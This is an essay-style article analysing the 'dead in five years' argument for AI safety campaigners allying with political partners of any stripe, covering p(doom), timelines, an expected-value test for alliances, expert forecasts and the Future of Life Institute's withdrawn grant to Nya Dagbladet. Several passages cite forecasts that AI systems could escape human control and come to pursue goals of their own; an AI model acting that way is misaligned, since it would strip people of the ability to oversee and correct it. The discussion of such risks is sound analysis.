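# The "if we are all dead in five years" argument for accepting allies of any politics

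## The argument and its premises

Some people who expect a human catastrophe within a few years, most often one caused by artificial intelligence (AI), argue that they should work with anyone who will help prevent it, whatever that person's politics. The name "if we are all dead in five years" paraphrases a family of such arguments and is not a quotation from any one author. The argument circulates mainly in the AI safety movement, a loose network of researchers, campaigners and donors who worry that AI could escape human control. Few of them support Donald Trump, and whether to accept allies of any politics became a more pressing question for them in 2025, when parts of the American populist right turned against the AI industry.

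In early September 2025, speakers at the National Conservatism conference, a gathering of the American nationalist right, attacked AI companies for reasons ranging from mass unemployment to blasphemy. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller called for a holy war against AI developers. Remmelt soon posted excerpts from a news story about the conference on LessWrong, a web forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, under the title *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025). (MAGA, for "Make America Great Again", is Trump's movement.) "Do we need to ally with these people?" one reader asked. Another replied that they did, that this was the difference between an ally and a friend, and that America had allied with the Soviet Union in the Second World War. When someone earnestly offers to help you save the world, the commenter added, "you hold your nose and shake their hand." A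 third commenter objected that the alliance might well repel anyone who lacked a fairly high "p(doom)" and was not "proportionately desperate".

The reader who had asked the question agreed with the reply, and explained that the question's exasperated tone was half a joke about the conference's religious ties and half a way of getting ready for the handshake. Both accepted the need for the alliance and only had to get over their distaste. The third commenter thought a person's willingness to put up with that distaste depends on how likely they think the catastrophe is. Conservatives at the conference faced the same choice from the other side. Michael Toscano, who directs a family-policy initiative on technology, urged them to join forces with labour unions, an idea the nationalist right would once have treated as heresy.

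### Existential risk, p(doom) and timelines

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second part covers futures in which people survive but never regain control of what happens to them.

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe, usually from AI. The term began as shorthand on LessWrong and reached newspapers in 2023. Published estimates range from near 0% to near 100%. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has put his below 0.01%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts his above 95%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given 10 to 25%. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a hundred years. The mean answer was 14.4% and the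 median was 5%.

These numbers do not all measure the same thing, which matters a good deal for an argument about the next five years. The survey covered the next century. The computer scientist Geoffrey Irving's figure of 50% is conditional on someone building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's figure, more than 10%, is for extinction within a decade of 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts the risk above 50% on his own impression, but at 10 to 20% after allowing for the views of others. Someone deciding how much to give up for an alliance would have to choose which of his two figures to act on.

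A timeline is a person's estimate of when the dangerous event or technology will arrive. Some recent timelines are very short. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the group member with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. An alliance justified by a particular date therefore depends on an estimate that is likely to change.

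The phrase "dead in five years" conflates a short timeline with a high p(doom). Suppose one person gives a 50% chance that dangerously capable AI arrives within five years and a 20% chance that, if it does, it promptly kills everyone. That person's chance of being killed by AI within five years is 10%. A colleague with the same timeline who puts the second figure at 90% gets 45%, and so has much more reason to be desperate.

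### Three versions

People reach the conclusion by different routes, and an objection that blocks one route can leave another open.

In the priority version, survival comes first because every other dispute depends on it. Nguyen's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) describes a meeting of left-wing and right-wing organisations in New Orleans in January 2026. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, kept hearing participants tell one another that they "will not have the luxury of debating all of those other issues" unless they got AI right. In the LessWrong thread, Miller similarly suggested that people who cared more about AI safety than about partisan politics should get to know the national conservatives. Neither statement depends on a date, because extinction would end the argument over immigration or taxes whether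 it came in 2028 or in 2080.

The short-horizon version depends almost entirely on when we expect to die. On this view, later harms count for little because we will probably not live to suffer them. Someone who expects to die soon could use the same reasoning to justify taking out a thirty-year loan. A person sure of dying next year also has the same reason to neglect their reputation whether or not they are trying to prevent extinction.

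In the necessity version of the argument, no acceptable set of allies is strong enough to succeed in time, so unacceptable ones have to be included. Barnett (2022) stated this version clearly, although he opposed such alliances. In December 2022 digital artists were protesting against AI image generators, and some people worried about AI risk considered joining them to slow the technology down. In *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, Barnett advised against this unless very powerful AI was less than five years away. In that case, he wrote, there might be little else to do than side with vaguely friendly groups and help them pass badly designed regulations, which would be "desperate, but sensible". His five years end in December 2027. If the automation of all white-collar work is a fair measure of "very powerful", Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds that AI will reach that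 level by then, which would mean that his exception already applied when he wrote.

Most real statements of the argument mix its versions. The post *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good by careful calculation, opens by claiming that superintelligence is "extremely near". It argues that political change comes from movements and concludes that "ideological discomfort is essential for a broad coalition". It cites the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny as a precedent, saying that he worked with white supremacists against Vladimir Putin. The word "essential" makes this mainly a necessity argument with a short deadline attached. The LessWrong reply about the Soviet Union combines necessity ("we do" need them) with priority (saving the world). It contains none of the short-horizon version,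 since holding one's nose means recognizing that the alliance has a drawback now.

### Five premises

Written out as an explicit argument, the reasoning looks like this:

1. A catastrophe is probably near.
2. The alliance would lower its probability.
3. The costs of the alliance are late, or they are small by comparison with what it would prevent.
4. No moral limit forbids the alliance.
5. No better option exists in time.

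Therefore, people who want to prevent the catastrophe should enter the alliance.

The priority version depends on the second half of premise 3, that the drawbacks are small by comparison. It needs a much weaker claim than premise 1. A 5% chance of extinction over a century is far from "probably near", yet many people would think it enough to put survival first. But the version does not show that, because everything else depends on survival, any improvement in the odds of survival is worth any sacrifice. People have to eat to do anything else, but they still refuse some meals. Those who hold the priority version also tend to pass quickly over premise 4, as if a moral limit were one more dispute that can wait. That claim needs its own defence.

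The short-horizon version needs premise 1 at full strength and the first half of premise 3, that the downsides come late. The person in the example above with a 10% chance of dying within five years has a 90% chance of living to face those downsides in year six. Even if a catastrophe is near, that alone doesn't settle where effort should go. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on planning under uncertain timelines, separates the probability of each timeline from its "leverage", the expected impact of a given strategy if that timeline is right. Someone can think a near catastrophe quite likely and still doubt that gaining new allies this year would help much.

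The necessity version depends almost entirely on premise 5, while premise 1 explains why time is short. Its defenders can accept that working with such allies does serious and immediate harm, so objections about reputation weaken this version the least of the three. It is also the most vulnerable of the three if someone can identify another option.

All three need premise 2, which the LessWrong commenters disagreed about most. The commenter who spoke of desperation was willing to suppose that survival mattered more even than liberal democracy, which is nearly everything the priority version requires. The commenter still rejected the alliance, expecting these particular allies to desert the cause. Others disagreed about how much power the allies had. Miller thought that the national conservatives had substantial influence in Washington, while another participant considered them a flashy faction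 that could at most break ties between larger ones. The allies' usefulness also depends on the goal. Nationalists may help a lot with a domestic ban but little with a treaty with China to limit the computing power used for AI, since some of them would like the United States to leave the United Nations.

These premises don't establish the slogan that usually accompanies them, to work with *anyone* who will help. Premises 2 to 5 concern one alliance, while the slogan requires them to be true of every possible partner, which nobody in these debates has tried to show. The commenter who rejected the MAGA movement would have accepted the Catholic Church because they considered its views about human dignity stable. So even if the argument is sound, it justifies alliances only one at a time. A partner's politics may not matter as a reason in itself, but it can still be evidence about whether the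 partner will help, what drawbacks the partnership will have and who will bear them.

### Forms of alliance

The word "ally" also covers very different acts. The table ranks seven of them by how much each side gives the other, from least to most.

| Form | What each side gives the other |
|---|---|
| Voting the same way | A vote on one question; the two sides need never speak |
| Parallel campaigns | Pressure on the same target, and perhaps a truce |
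| A joint statement | Its name beside the other's, under an agreed text |
| A shared stage | Its audience, and a public sign that the other deserves a hearing |
| Money | Means that the other may be able to turn to its other causes |
| A shared organisation | Staff, contacts and a say in what happens next |
| Leadership | The power to decide for both |

Each step down the table generally gives the partner more that it can use for purposes outside the shared goal, and is harder to take back. The order is only approximate, since a grant tied to a single bill may commit the donor to less than a warm embrace on a stage would.

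Some people who accept the urgency still favour only loose forms of cooperation. *The current AI strategic landscape*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the concern that the movement does "not have time for slow going" and supports interesting the right in AI safety. Yet it recommends "supportive non-coordination", the second-lowest form in the table, in which left and right each campaign honestly in their own way and wish each other well. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which came out of the New Orleans meeting, is a joint statement. Its signatories include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, told Nguyen that a teachers' union can press lawmakers on child safety only so hard by itself, but that lawmakers become nervous when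 other unions, religious organisations and some allies from the opposite party press too. A list of names produces that effect without the signatories having to fund one another or merge.

Barnett made a similar distinction when readers challenged him. He wrote that he would not endorse funding the artists' lobbying group, but was "certainly not asking people to refuse to collaborate or associate" with anyone he might consider a neo-luddite. One critic objected that rules of the form "don't ally with X on topic Y" are too abstract to guide any real decision. This objection is fair, and it applies equally to rules of the form "do ally with X".

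A hypothetical example shows why the form matters. Suppose that a bill to license the largest AI training runs needs votes from both parties, and that a safety group estimates it has a 20% chance of passing if the group campaigns alone. A nationalist organisation that mainly campaigns to take the vote away from naturalised immigrants also supports the bill. It proposes a merger, with one donor list and its own chairman in charge. The safety group estimates that the bill's chances would rise to 35% if the nationalists campaigned for it separately, but only to 30% after a merger, because some left-wing legislators would abandon a bill they associated with the chairman. If passed, the bill would cut the probability of human extinction by one percentage point.

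The separate campaigns add 15 points to the bill's chances, and so take 0.15 percentage points off the probability of extinction. With eight billion people alive, that saves 12 million lives in expectation. Anyone who accepts these figures has a strong reason to welcome the nationalists' campaign and, at the least, not to attack it. The merger saves only two-thirds as many, 8 million, and has greater drawbacks in every other way. But it still looks good to someone who compares it with campaigning alone, since it gives the bill a 30% chance instead of 20%. This is the most likely way for a careful person to go wrong with the argument. The merger satisfies premise 2, and an enthusiast can talk themselves into believing that it satisfies premise 3. It fails premise 5, because a lower form of alliance with the same partner would be better.

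The nationalists might threaten to withhold their support unless the safety group merges with them. If they meant it, the choice would be between 30% and 20%, and the merger would be worth considering again. But they want the bill for their own reasons, so the threat is not very credible, though a safety group panicking about its deadline would find it hard to refuse them.

The example is much less comfortable if the merger would raise the bill's chances to 37% instead of lowering them to 30%. That two-point advantage over separate campaigns would reduce the probability of extinction by only 0.02 percentage points, but would still save 1.6 million lives in expectation. A strict believer in the priority version would then have to merge. The only remaining ground for refusal would be premise 4, that there are things one may not help to do to naturalised immigrants even with that much at stake.

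### Persuasion, compromise and infiltration

All of these forms can be part of an instrumental alliance, which is cooperation for a shared goal between parties who do not share the values behind it. A participant in the LessWrong thread expressed this attitude by saying it was enough for the conservatives to be on board with "stop building AGI", for whatever reason. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Three other activities are easy to confuse with an instrumental alliance, but the five premises do not justify them in the same way.

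Persuasion across party lines aims to change what the other side believes. This was partly the aim of Miller's conference speech, which he posted on LessWrong as geoffreymiller under the title *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025). He was already an established figure in AI safety circles. The forum member Kaj Sotala replied that appealing to conservatives in their own language and values was a laudable aim, but that much of the speech seemed instead to demonise anyone connected with building AI. If persuasion works, the listener comes to fear extinction too, so the two sides begin to share a motive and their alliance becomes less instrumental. Persuasion doesn't need an emergency to justify it, but it can still have some of the drawbacks of an alliance, since a speaker at a political conference appears alongside everyone else on the programme.

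In a compromise on the goal, one side gives up part of what it was trying to achieve. This was Barnett's main worry about the artists. He saw nothing wrong with telling them that he too favoured delay, though for another reason, but he objected to helping them pass their own policies on the theory that anything was better than nothing. AI development depends on computing power, data and better algorithms, and a strict copyright law would restrict only the data. It might leave companies training their models on works more than 95 years old, and deprive safety researchers of material they need, while the rest of the technology advanced. A bad law might also be hard to replace. One reader replied that this was an argument against adopting the artists' agenda, not against allying with them on particular points. Another reviewed their likely demands and judged that compulsory labels on AI-made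 content would be slightly good for safety, but had no firm view on most of the others. An instrumental alliance ought to proceed in this way, with each partner keeping its own goal and supporting the other's proposals where the two goals coincide.

Infiltration means joining the other side under a false description in order to steer it. *The current AI strategic landscape* rules it out, expressing "zero interest in pretending to be conservative" and none in making conservatives pretend to be leftists. The line between infiltration and alliance is not always sharp. Barnett thought that backing the artists' policies for an unstated purpose might already be mildly dishonest, and a campaigner who asks how to "use" populist feeling is at least close to the line. An instrumental alliance is not infiltration as long as each partner knows, or could easily find out, why the other is there. The artists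 could then decide whether they wanted help from people who had no objection to AI art and were afraid of something else.

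## How a near deadline changes the weight of later costs

The merger calculation included only the bill's chances of passing. It left out the later harms to the safety group. Donors would leave, colleagues would stop trusting it, and half the country would regard its policy as the other side's. People who hold the short-horizon version of the argument give these harms little weight. A short calculation shows how much weight the harms deserve.

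### The condition for accepting an ally

Let p be the probability of catastrophe if the group refuses the ally, and let Δ (delta) be the amount by which the alliance lowers it. Let V be the value of surviving, and R the later cost of the alliance, which the group pays only if we survive. Without the alliance we survive with probability 1 − p and get V, so the expected value is (1 − p)V. With the alliance we survive with probability 1 − p + Δ, but what we then get is V − R. The group should accept the ally if

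(1 − p + Δ)(V − R) > (1 − p)V.

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves ΔV > (1 − p + Δ)R, which is the same as

R/V < Δ/(1 − p + Δ).

The left side is the later cost as a share of the value of survival, and the right side is the largest share worth accepting. Suppose the alliance lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, so that Δ = 0.01. Someone who puts p at 10% should accept a later cost of up to 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1% of the value of survival. The limit rises to 2% with p at 50%, 9% with p at 90%, and 50% with p at 99%.

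Despair does raise how much it is reasonable to give up, so the short-horizon version of the argument shouldn't be dismissed as panic. If the chance of death is 99%, an alliance that doubles the chance of survival raises it from 1% to 2%. Giving up half of what a surviving world would be worth is then an even trade.

The formula does not, however, justify treating the later cost, R, as zero. R disappears only in the futures where everyone dies, and in those futures the alliance has failed. With p at 90%, accepting the ally leaves survivors in 11 futures out of 100, and they bear R in all 11, including the one that the alliance rescued. Anyone who assumes there is no chance of surviving to bear R has also assumed that the alliance cannot work. The formula does not reduce immediate costs at all, and some of the damage to a reputation may be immediate.

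The ceilings rise so quickly because the calculation generously assumes that Δ stays at one percentage point however bad things get. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how donors worried about AI should spread their spending over time, and treats the chance of success as an S-shaped function of how well prepared the world is. On such a curve, extra preparation achieves most in the middle and very little near the bottom, where the situation is almost hopeless. A simple curve of this shape results if an ally multiplies the odds of survival (the chance of surviving divided by the chance of dying) by the same number at every level of risk. If that number is 1.04, an ally raises a 50% chance of survival to about 51%, a 10% chance to about 10.4%, and a 1% chance to only about 1.04%.

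| p without the ally | Highest acceptable R/V if the ally always removes one point | Highest acceptable R/V if the ally multiplies the odds of survival by 1.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| 99% | 50% | 3.8% |

In the right-hand column, moving from an even chance to near-certain doom only doubles the acceptable cost, which never reaches 4%. Anyone who claims the 50% ceiling has to believe both that the situation is almost hopeless and that this particular ally would double our chances. People in despair often believe the first, but the second needs its own evidence and is somewhat hard to reconcile with the first.

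### When survival is worth almost everything

If V counts only the eight billion people now alive, 1.1% of V is 88 million lives. Someone who puts p at 10% should be willing to accept a later cost of up to that size to lower p by one percentage point. Any loss of donors or goodwill would be far smaller. Raising p to 90% increases the maximum acceptable cost to about 730 million lives, but this changes nobody's decision, since the alliance already passed the test at 10%. If V also includes the generations who would never be born, R/V is even smaller.

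The short horizon therefore makes very little difference to people who value survival this highly. They may talk about five years, but their reasoning would be much the same with fifty, and they hold the priority version whether they know it or not. In *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that the case for AI safety in general "isn't about imminence".

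Because V is so large, whether an alliance is justified depends mostly on whether Δ is positive. Even a tiny positive Δ is enough to justify a large later loss. When p = 10%, an alliance that lowers the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point justifies a later loss of almost 900,000 lives. If Δ is negative, the right side of the condition is negative too, and the alliance fails even if it causes no later harm. Even someone who cares only about survival can't justify an alliance just by citing the value of survival, because an alliance that backfires puts the same V at risk. Whether mixed alliances tend to help or to backfire is an empirical question.

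Much of what people call reputational cost belongs in Δ, because a safety group that legislators no longer trust is worse at preventing the catastrophe next year. This damage could reverse the answer when counted in Δ, even though it looks trivial beside eight billion lives when counted in R.

The horizon matters again if we count only the interests of people who already exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) does this in a working paper on when to build superintelligence. He compares the technology to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will eventually die without it. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting on these terms, and that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

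On this view, an alliance to delay AI has a later cost far larger than embarrassment. Roughly 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would have saved all of them and the alliance delays it by two years. R is then 120 million lives. For an alliance that lowers p by one percentage point, this is above the ceiling of 88 million at p = 10% but below the ceiling of 157 million at p = 50%. Two people who agree on how useful the ally is could therefore reasonably disagree about the alliance just because they disagree about p. The assumption about superintelligence is strong, though, and most people who argue about allies have much smaller costs in mind.

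### When the danger has more than one date

So far p has covered a single danger. But nobody knows when the danger will come, and an alliance can make one period safer and another more dangerous.

Suppose that, without an alliance, there is a 30% chance that AI kills everyone within five years, a 40% chance that it does so later, and a 30% chance that it never does. A safety group allies with the party in power, which keeps its promise to pass emergency limits on AI training. The chance that AI kills everyone within five years falls to 27%. But voters come to see the limits as that party's project, and its rivals repeal them after winning an election. The chance that AI kills everyone later rises to 44%, so our chance of surviving both periods falls from 30% to 29%.

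Some of that rise would have happened whatever the rivals did, because people rescued from the near danger live on to face the later one. If the later danger had stayed at 40 chances in 70 for anyone who reached it, it would have ended about 42% of all futures, and survival would have improved to 31%. The backlash caused the rest of the rise. People inside the campaign would have found it hard to foresee, because for five years every measure they had of their own success would have looked good.

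The result changes if the total danger stays at 70% but most of it comes sooner, with 60% falling within five years and 10% later. The alliance again lowers the near danger by three percentage points, to 57%, and raises the later danger by a tenth, to 11%. Survival rises from 30% to 32%, so the alliance is now a good choice, though it was a mistake in the first case.

A near deadline, as distinct from a high p, can therefore justify an alliance that would otherwise do harm. But most of the danger has to fall while the ally is helping, with little remaining once the ally's help becomes a liability. A large near danger is not enough by itself. "We may well be dead in five years" is compatible with both sets of figures.

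### Discounting for extinction

Economists had a standard way to account for the risk of extinction long before anyone applied it to choosing allies. Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change, which the British government published in 2006, discounted the welfare of future people by 0.1% a year because something might wipe out humanity before they were born. At that rate, a cost keeps 99.5% of its weight after five years and about 90% after a century. Critics said Stern's case for prompt and expensive action depended mainly on a low discount rate.

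A much higher annual risk greatly reduces the weight of later costs. If the chance of extinction were 10% every year, a cost would keep 59% of its weight after five years and 12% after twenty. This is the defensible part of the short-horizon version. But Stern's rate covered disasters that climate policy could not prevent, such as an asteroid. An alliance against AI risk is supposed to lower the rate, and the better it works, the more the later costs count. The same discount applies to the benefits of being alive in year six, which is why the chance of survival multiplies both V and R in the condition above.

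The risk from AI may not be constant from year to year. Many people who fear AI expect a single dangerous transition, after which the world is either lost or fairly safe. Someone who gives us a 50% chance of getting through should give half weight to a cost that arrives in 2035, just after the transition, and the same weight to one that arrives in 2080, because the extra years add little risk.

Donors face a similar problem with money, and the literature on it is more developed than the literature on allies. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a single donor divides spending between research and influence, saves the rest, and tries to maximise the probability that AGI goes well. The best spending rate depends strongly on when AGI is expected. If the median date is 2030 and safety is hard to achieve, the donor should spend about 35% of the capital each year for the rest of the decade. With a median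 of 2040 the figure drops to about 8%, and with 2050 to about 5%. (Donors in the effective altruism movement were then spending 3% at most.) If safety is easy, the date matters less, and the figures are 25%, 18% and 15%. A higher discount rate for other catastrophes also favours spending earlier.

A movement can treat its reputation like a donor's fund and draw it down faster as the deadline approaches. Even in the most urgent case, the donor still has about two-thirds of the money left at the end of an average year. The comparison is rough, since a donor can spend 35% of a fund, but a person either appears on a stage or doesn't.

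Cook and Corlouer also considered a "fire alarm", a warning shortly before AGI arrives that tells the donor the date. Compared with having no alarm, keeping money back to spend after it gave a result 36% better when 10% of the capital was spent over a final six months, and 56% better when 20% was spent over a final year. The prospect of an alarm also raised the best rate of spending beforehand, which somewhat surprised the modellers. The result is therefore no argument for doing nothing until the emergency is unmistakable in order to keep one's reputation intact.

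The closest parallel to the dispute about allies is a revision to another model, the one in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. An earlier draft gave no value to the capital that donors still hold after AGI arrives, and under some conditions the best plan was to spend the entire budget at once. The revised model counts that capital, so the best plan is to spend much less each decade, though still faster when timelines are shorter. People who say that reputation won't matter because we will all be dead make the same assumption as the earlier draft, that whatever is left after the deadline has no value.

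### Current forecasts

Forecasters disagree widely about how near the deadline is. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid advance in mathematics did much to persuade him. He argues that AI research mostly rewards the abilities that produced this advance, which are persistence and a knack for combining ideas from neighbouring fields.

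Two weeks later he hosted Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland belongs. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel puts Erdil's probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20% and Kokotajlo's at above 50%. Patel uses the term to mean a burst of progress that leaves AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two differ mainly over whether AI could keep improving AI research for long with a fixed supply of computing power and data. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that it could.

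Larger panels expect a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expects AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

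These panels may well underestimate the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and experts had underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it, and someone who read their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done well.

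Forecasters with short timelines have changed their estimates too. When GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, most of the people interviewed for *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* said that their timelines had lengthened slightly over the year. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier again, after concluding from an outside evaluation of Anthropic that AI was already making AI progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive model had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. A group that accepted an embarrassing ally because the predicted date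 was near would have seen its reason weaken and then return within about a year, and it would have had the ally the whole time.

Forecasting what AI will be able to do is also different from forecasting that everyone will die. Patel opened the November discussion by describing Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI is likely to kill us all within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying he did not think we would "probably all be dead in a couple years". He thought that unless AI companies slow down substantially, humans will probably lose control and AIs with goals of their own will be in charge. That would still be an existential catastrophe, and a campaign group's good name might not count for much in such a world. But it is a different prediction from the one in the slogan, and it depends on whether AI companies slow down.

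The alignment researcher Paul Christiano separates the two kinds of forecast more clearly. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him two months later putting the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down, and the risk of losing control in that year at nearer 10% than 1%. Using the first number as p in the formula would overstate the danger about threefold.

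Most estimates of mass death are far lower. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year span. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts this at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If it is rapid, so that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work, the figures are 1% and 10%. So most of the gap between these experts and the alarmed minority would remain even if everyone agreed that AI was about to become extremely capable, because they disagree about what such an AI would do.

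When the forecast doesn't assume a particular pace of progress, the experts' median is 0.3% by 2030 and 5% by 2100, or about 0.07% a year. That is lower than the small rate Stern used, even though it includes disasters well short of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) put a similar question to four leading AI models, whose median answers were 0.47% by 2030 and 12.3% by 2100. Their answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

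*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a study of 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" by 2030. Either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion would count as catastrophic. A campaigner could quote the finding accurately in support of "dead in five years," even though it includes outcomes much milder than everyone dying.

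Nobody can check the extinction forecasts the way Todd checked the forecasts of progress. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) points out that the usual test of a forecaster is to set a deadline and wait, which "is not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans. He also quotes Hinton's admission that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Harford notes that smaller disasters may offer some guidance, because people will survive to count them.

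The disagreement matters to the choice of allies mainly because it limits Δ, since no alliance can remove more danger than there is. Someone who accepts the experts' 0.3% for the years to 2030 cannot also believe that a new ally would reduce it by a full percentage point. An alliance that removed a tenth of that danger would have a Δ of 0.03 percentage points. With eight billion lives at stake, this would still justify a later loss of 2.4 million lives, so the alliance passes the test easily as long as Δ is positive. But a gain that small is easily wiped out, for example by a backlash that adds 0.05 percentage points to the danger after 2030.

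## What reputational costs are and when they arrive

A reputational cost is the loss of trust, credibility or support that comes from associating with an ally. Some of these losses arrive within hours and others take thirty years. The short-horizon version of the argument can justify discounting only the late ones.

A group's reputation is other people's willingness to believe or support it without checking everything for themselves. This trust builds slowly, because each accurate report or kept promise is only weak evidence about the next one. A group can lose it quickly, because a single act may change how people interpret everything that came before. A legislator who learns that a campaign group backed an extremist will wonder what else the group failed to notice. A group that makes an alliance can't choose how much trust it will lose, because other people decide that. It also has a separate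 reputation with each audience, so one ally can raise its standing with Republican voters and lower it with university scientists.

### Five costs

People who object to an ally for reputational reasons may mean any of five losses. The timings below are rough because they are based on a handful of cases.

| Cost | When it tends to arrive | Whether the group can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost credibility with experts and officials | Days to months after they learn of the alliance | Often, through good later work |
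| Loss of existing supporters | Hours to months | Partly, if the group can explain itself |
| Splits inside the organisation | Weeks to decades | Sometimes, by a vote or a change of leaders |
| Blame for what the ally does later | Years to decades | Hardly at all, since the ally controls its own conduct |
| Embarrassment if the predicted date passes | On the date, or earlier if progress disappoints | Partly, if the group was open about its uncertainty |

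Losses of credibility and supporters nearly always occur within five years, and splits often do. The short-horizon version of the argument gives no reason to discount losses that come this early, because even someone certain to die in year six would spend the first five years with fewer donors, quarrelling colleagues and officials who no longer return calls. In the acceptance condition, these losses count against Δ and are not included in R.

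The short-horizon version of the argument works best against the concern that a group will be blamed for what its ally does later. Embarrassment over a wrong date differs from other reputational costs because a group suffers it only if the catastrophe comes late or never comes. It results from the reason the group gave for accepting the ally, and may have nothing to do with the ally itself.

### The offer to Nya Dagbladet

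In August 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) promised $100,000 to a foundation that the editors of Nya Dagbladet, a small Swedish online newspaper, were setting up. FLI's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, signed the letter. The Swedish anti-racist magazine Expo obtained the letter through a public records request, published the story in January 2023 and described the newspaper as pro-Nazi. Nya Dagbladet's editor-in-chief, Markus Andersson, had written an editorial for Holocaust Remembrance Day disputing that six million Jews were killed. Before Sweden's 2022 election, another of its editors had urged readers to vote for the Nordic Resistance Movement, a violent neo-Nazi group.

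FLI was to pay the grant once the foundation was officially registered. Before then, a county official doubted that the foundation could survive on its starting funds of about $9,500. Andersson replied in early September that an American donor had approved a grant. The county refused to count the grant because it had not yet been paid, but registered the foundation in October after other changes to its application.

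FLI withdrew in November. Its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) describes a seven-step grant process. The proposal passed the first vetting, and the letter of intent was step four. At step five, a further check found that the newspaper had endorsed "ethnopluralism", the doctrine that ethnic groups should live in separate territories. FLI never sent a binding contract or paid anything. It maintains that the letter only expressed an intention, although according to Expo, FLI told the editors in the message that it had approved the grant.

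The explanations came slowly and did some damage themselves. When Expo wrote in mid-December, Tegmark replied that FLI had approved no grants to anyone in Scandinavia. He stopped answering once Expo showed him his own letter. A law firm then wrote for FLI that it had decided against the grant before any journalist asked. FLI later explained that Tegmark's mother had died on the day Expo first enquired. It also denied favouritism towards Tegmark's brother, a journalist who had written for the newspaper without pay and would have received nothing from the grant.

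FLI did not knowingly accept a far-right ally, so the case is not a pure test of the argument. Its first vetting had classed the newspaper as right of centre and anti-establishment. FLI had also noticed that few other Swedish newspapers opposed stationing nuclear weapons in the country, a position that suited its own work on nuclear risk. Tegmark told VICE World News that public debate was so full of loose name-calling that many accusations of extremism "are open to question upon examination". But a group that has decided to overlook its partners' politics is especially likely to make this mistake, because it has less reason to investigate them and may find out what they are only after it has signed something.

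FLI's own supporters reacted within hours. According to one participant's timeline in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *FLI FAQ on the rejected grant proposal controversy*, the head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, speaking personally, wrote six hours after Expo published that anyone who would knowingly fund neo-Nazis should have no place in the community. Tegmark answered the next evening, in a reply some readers found defensive. After FLI's fuller statement, the communications head apologised for demanding a response so quickly, and other participants thought the community owed FLI an apology too. One participant who worked at the same centre still suspected that something had gone very wrong, because funders do not usually announce a sum before deciding whether the recipient deserves it.

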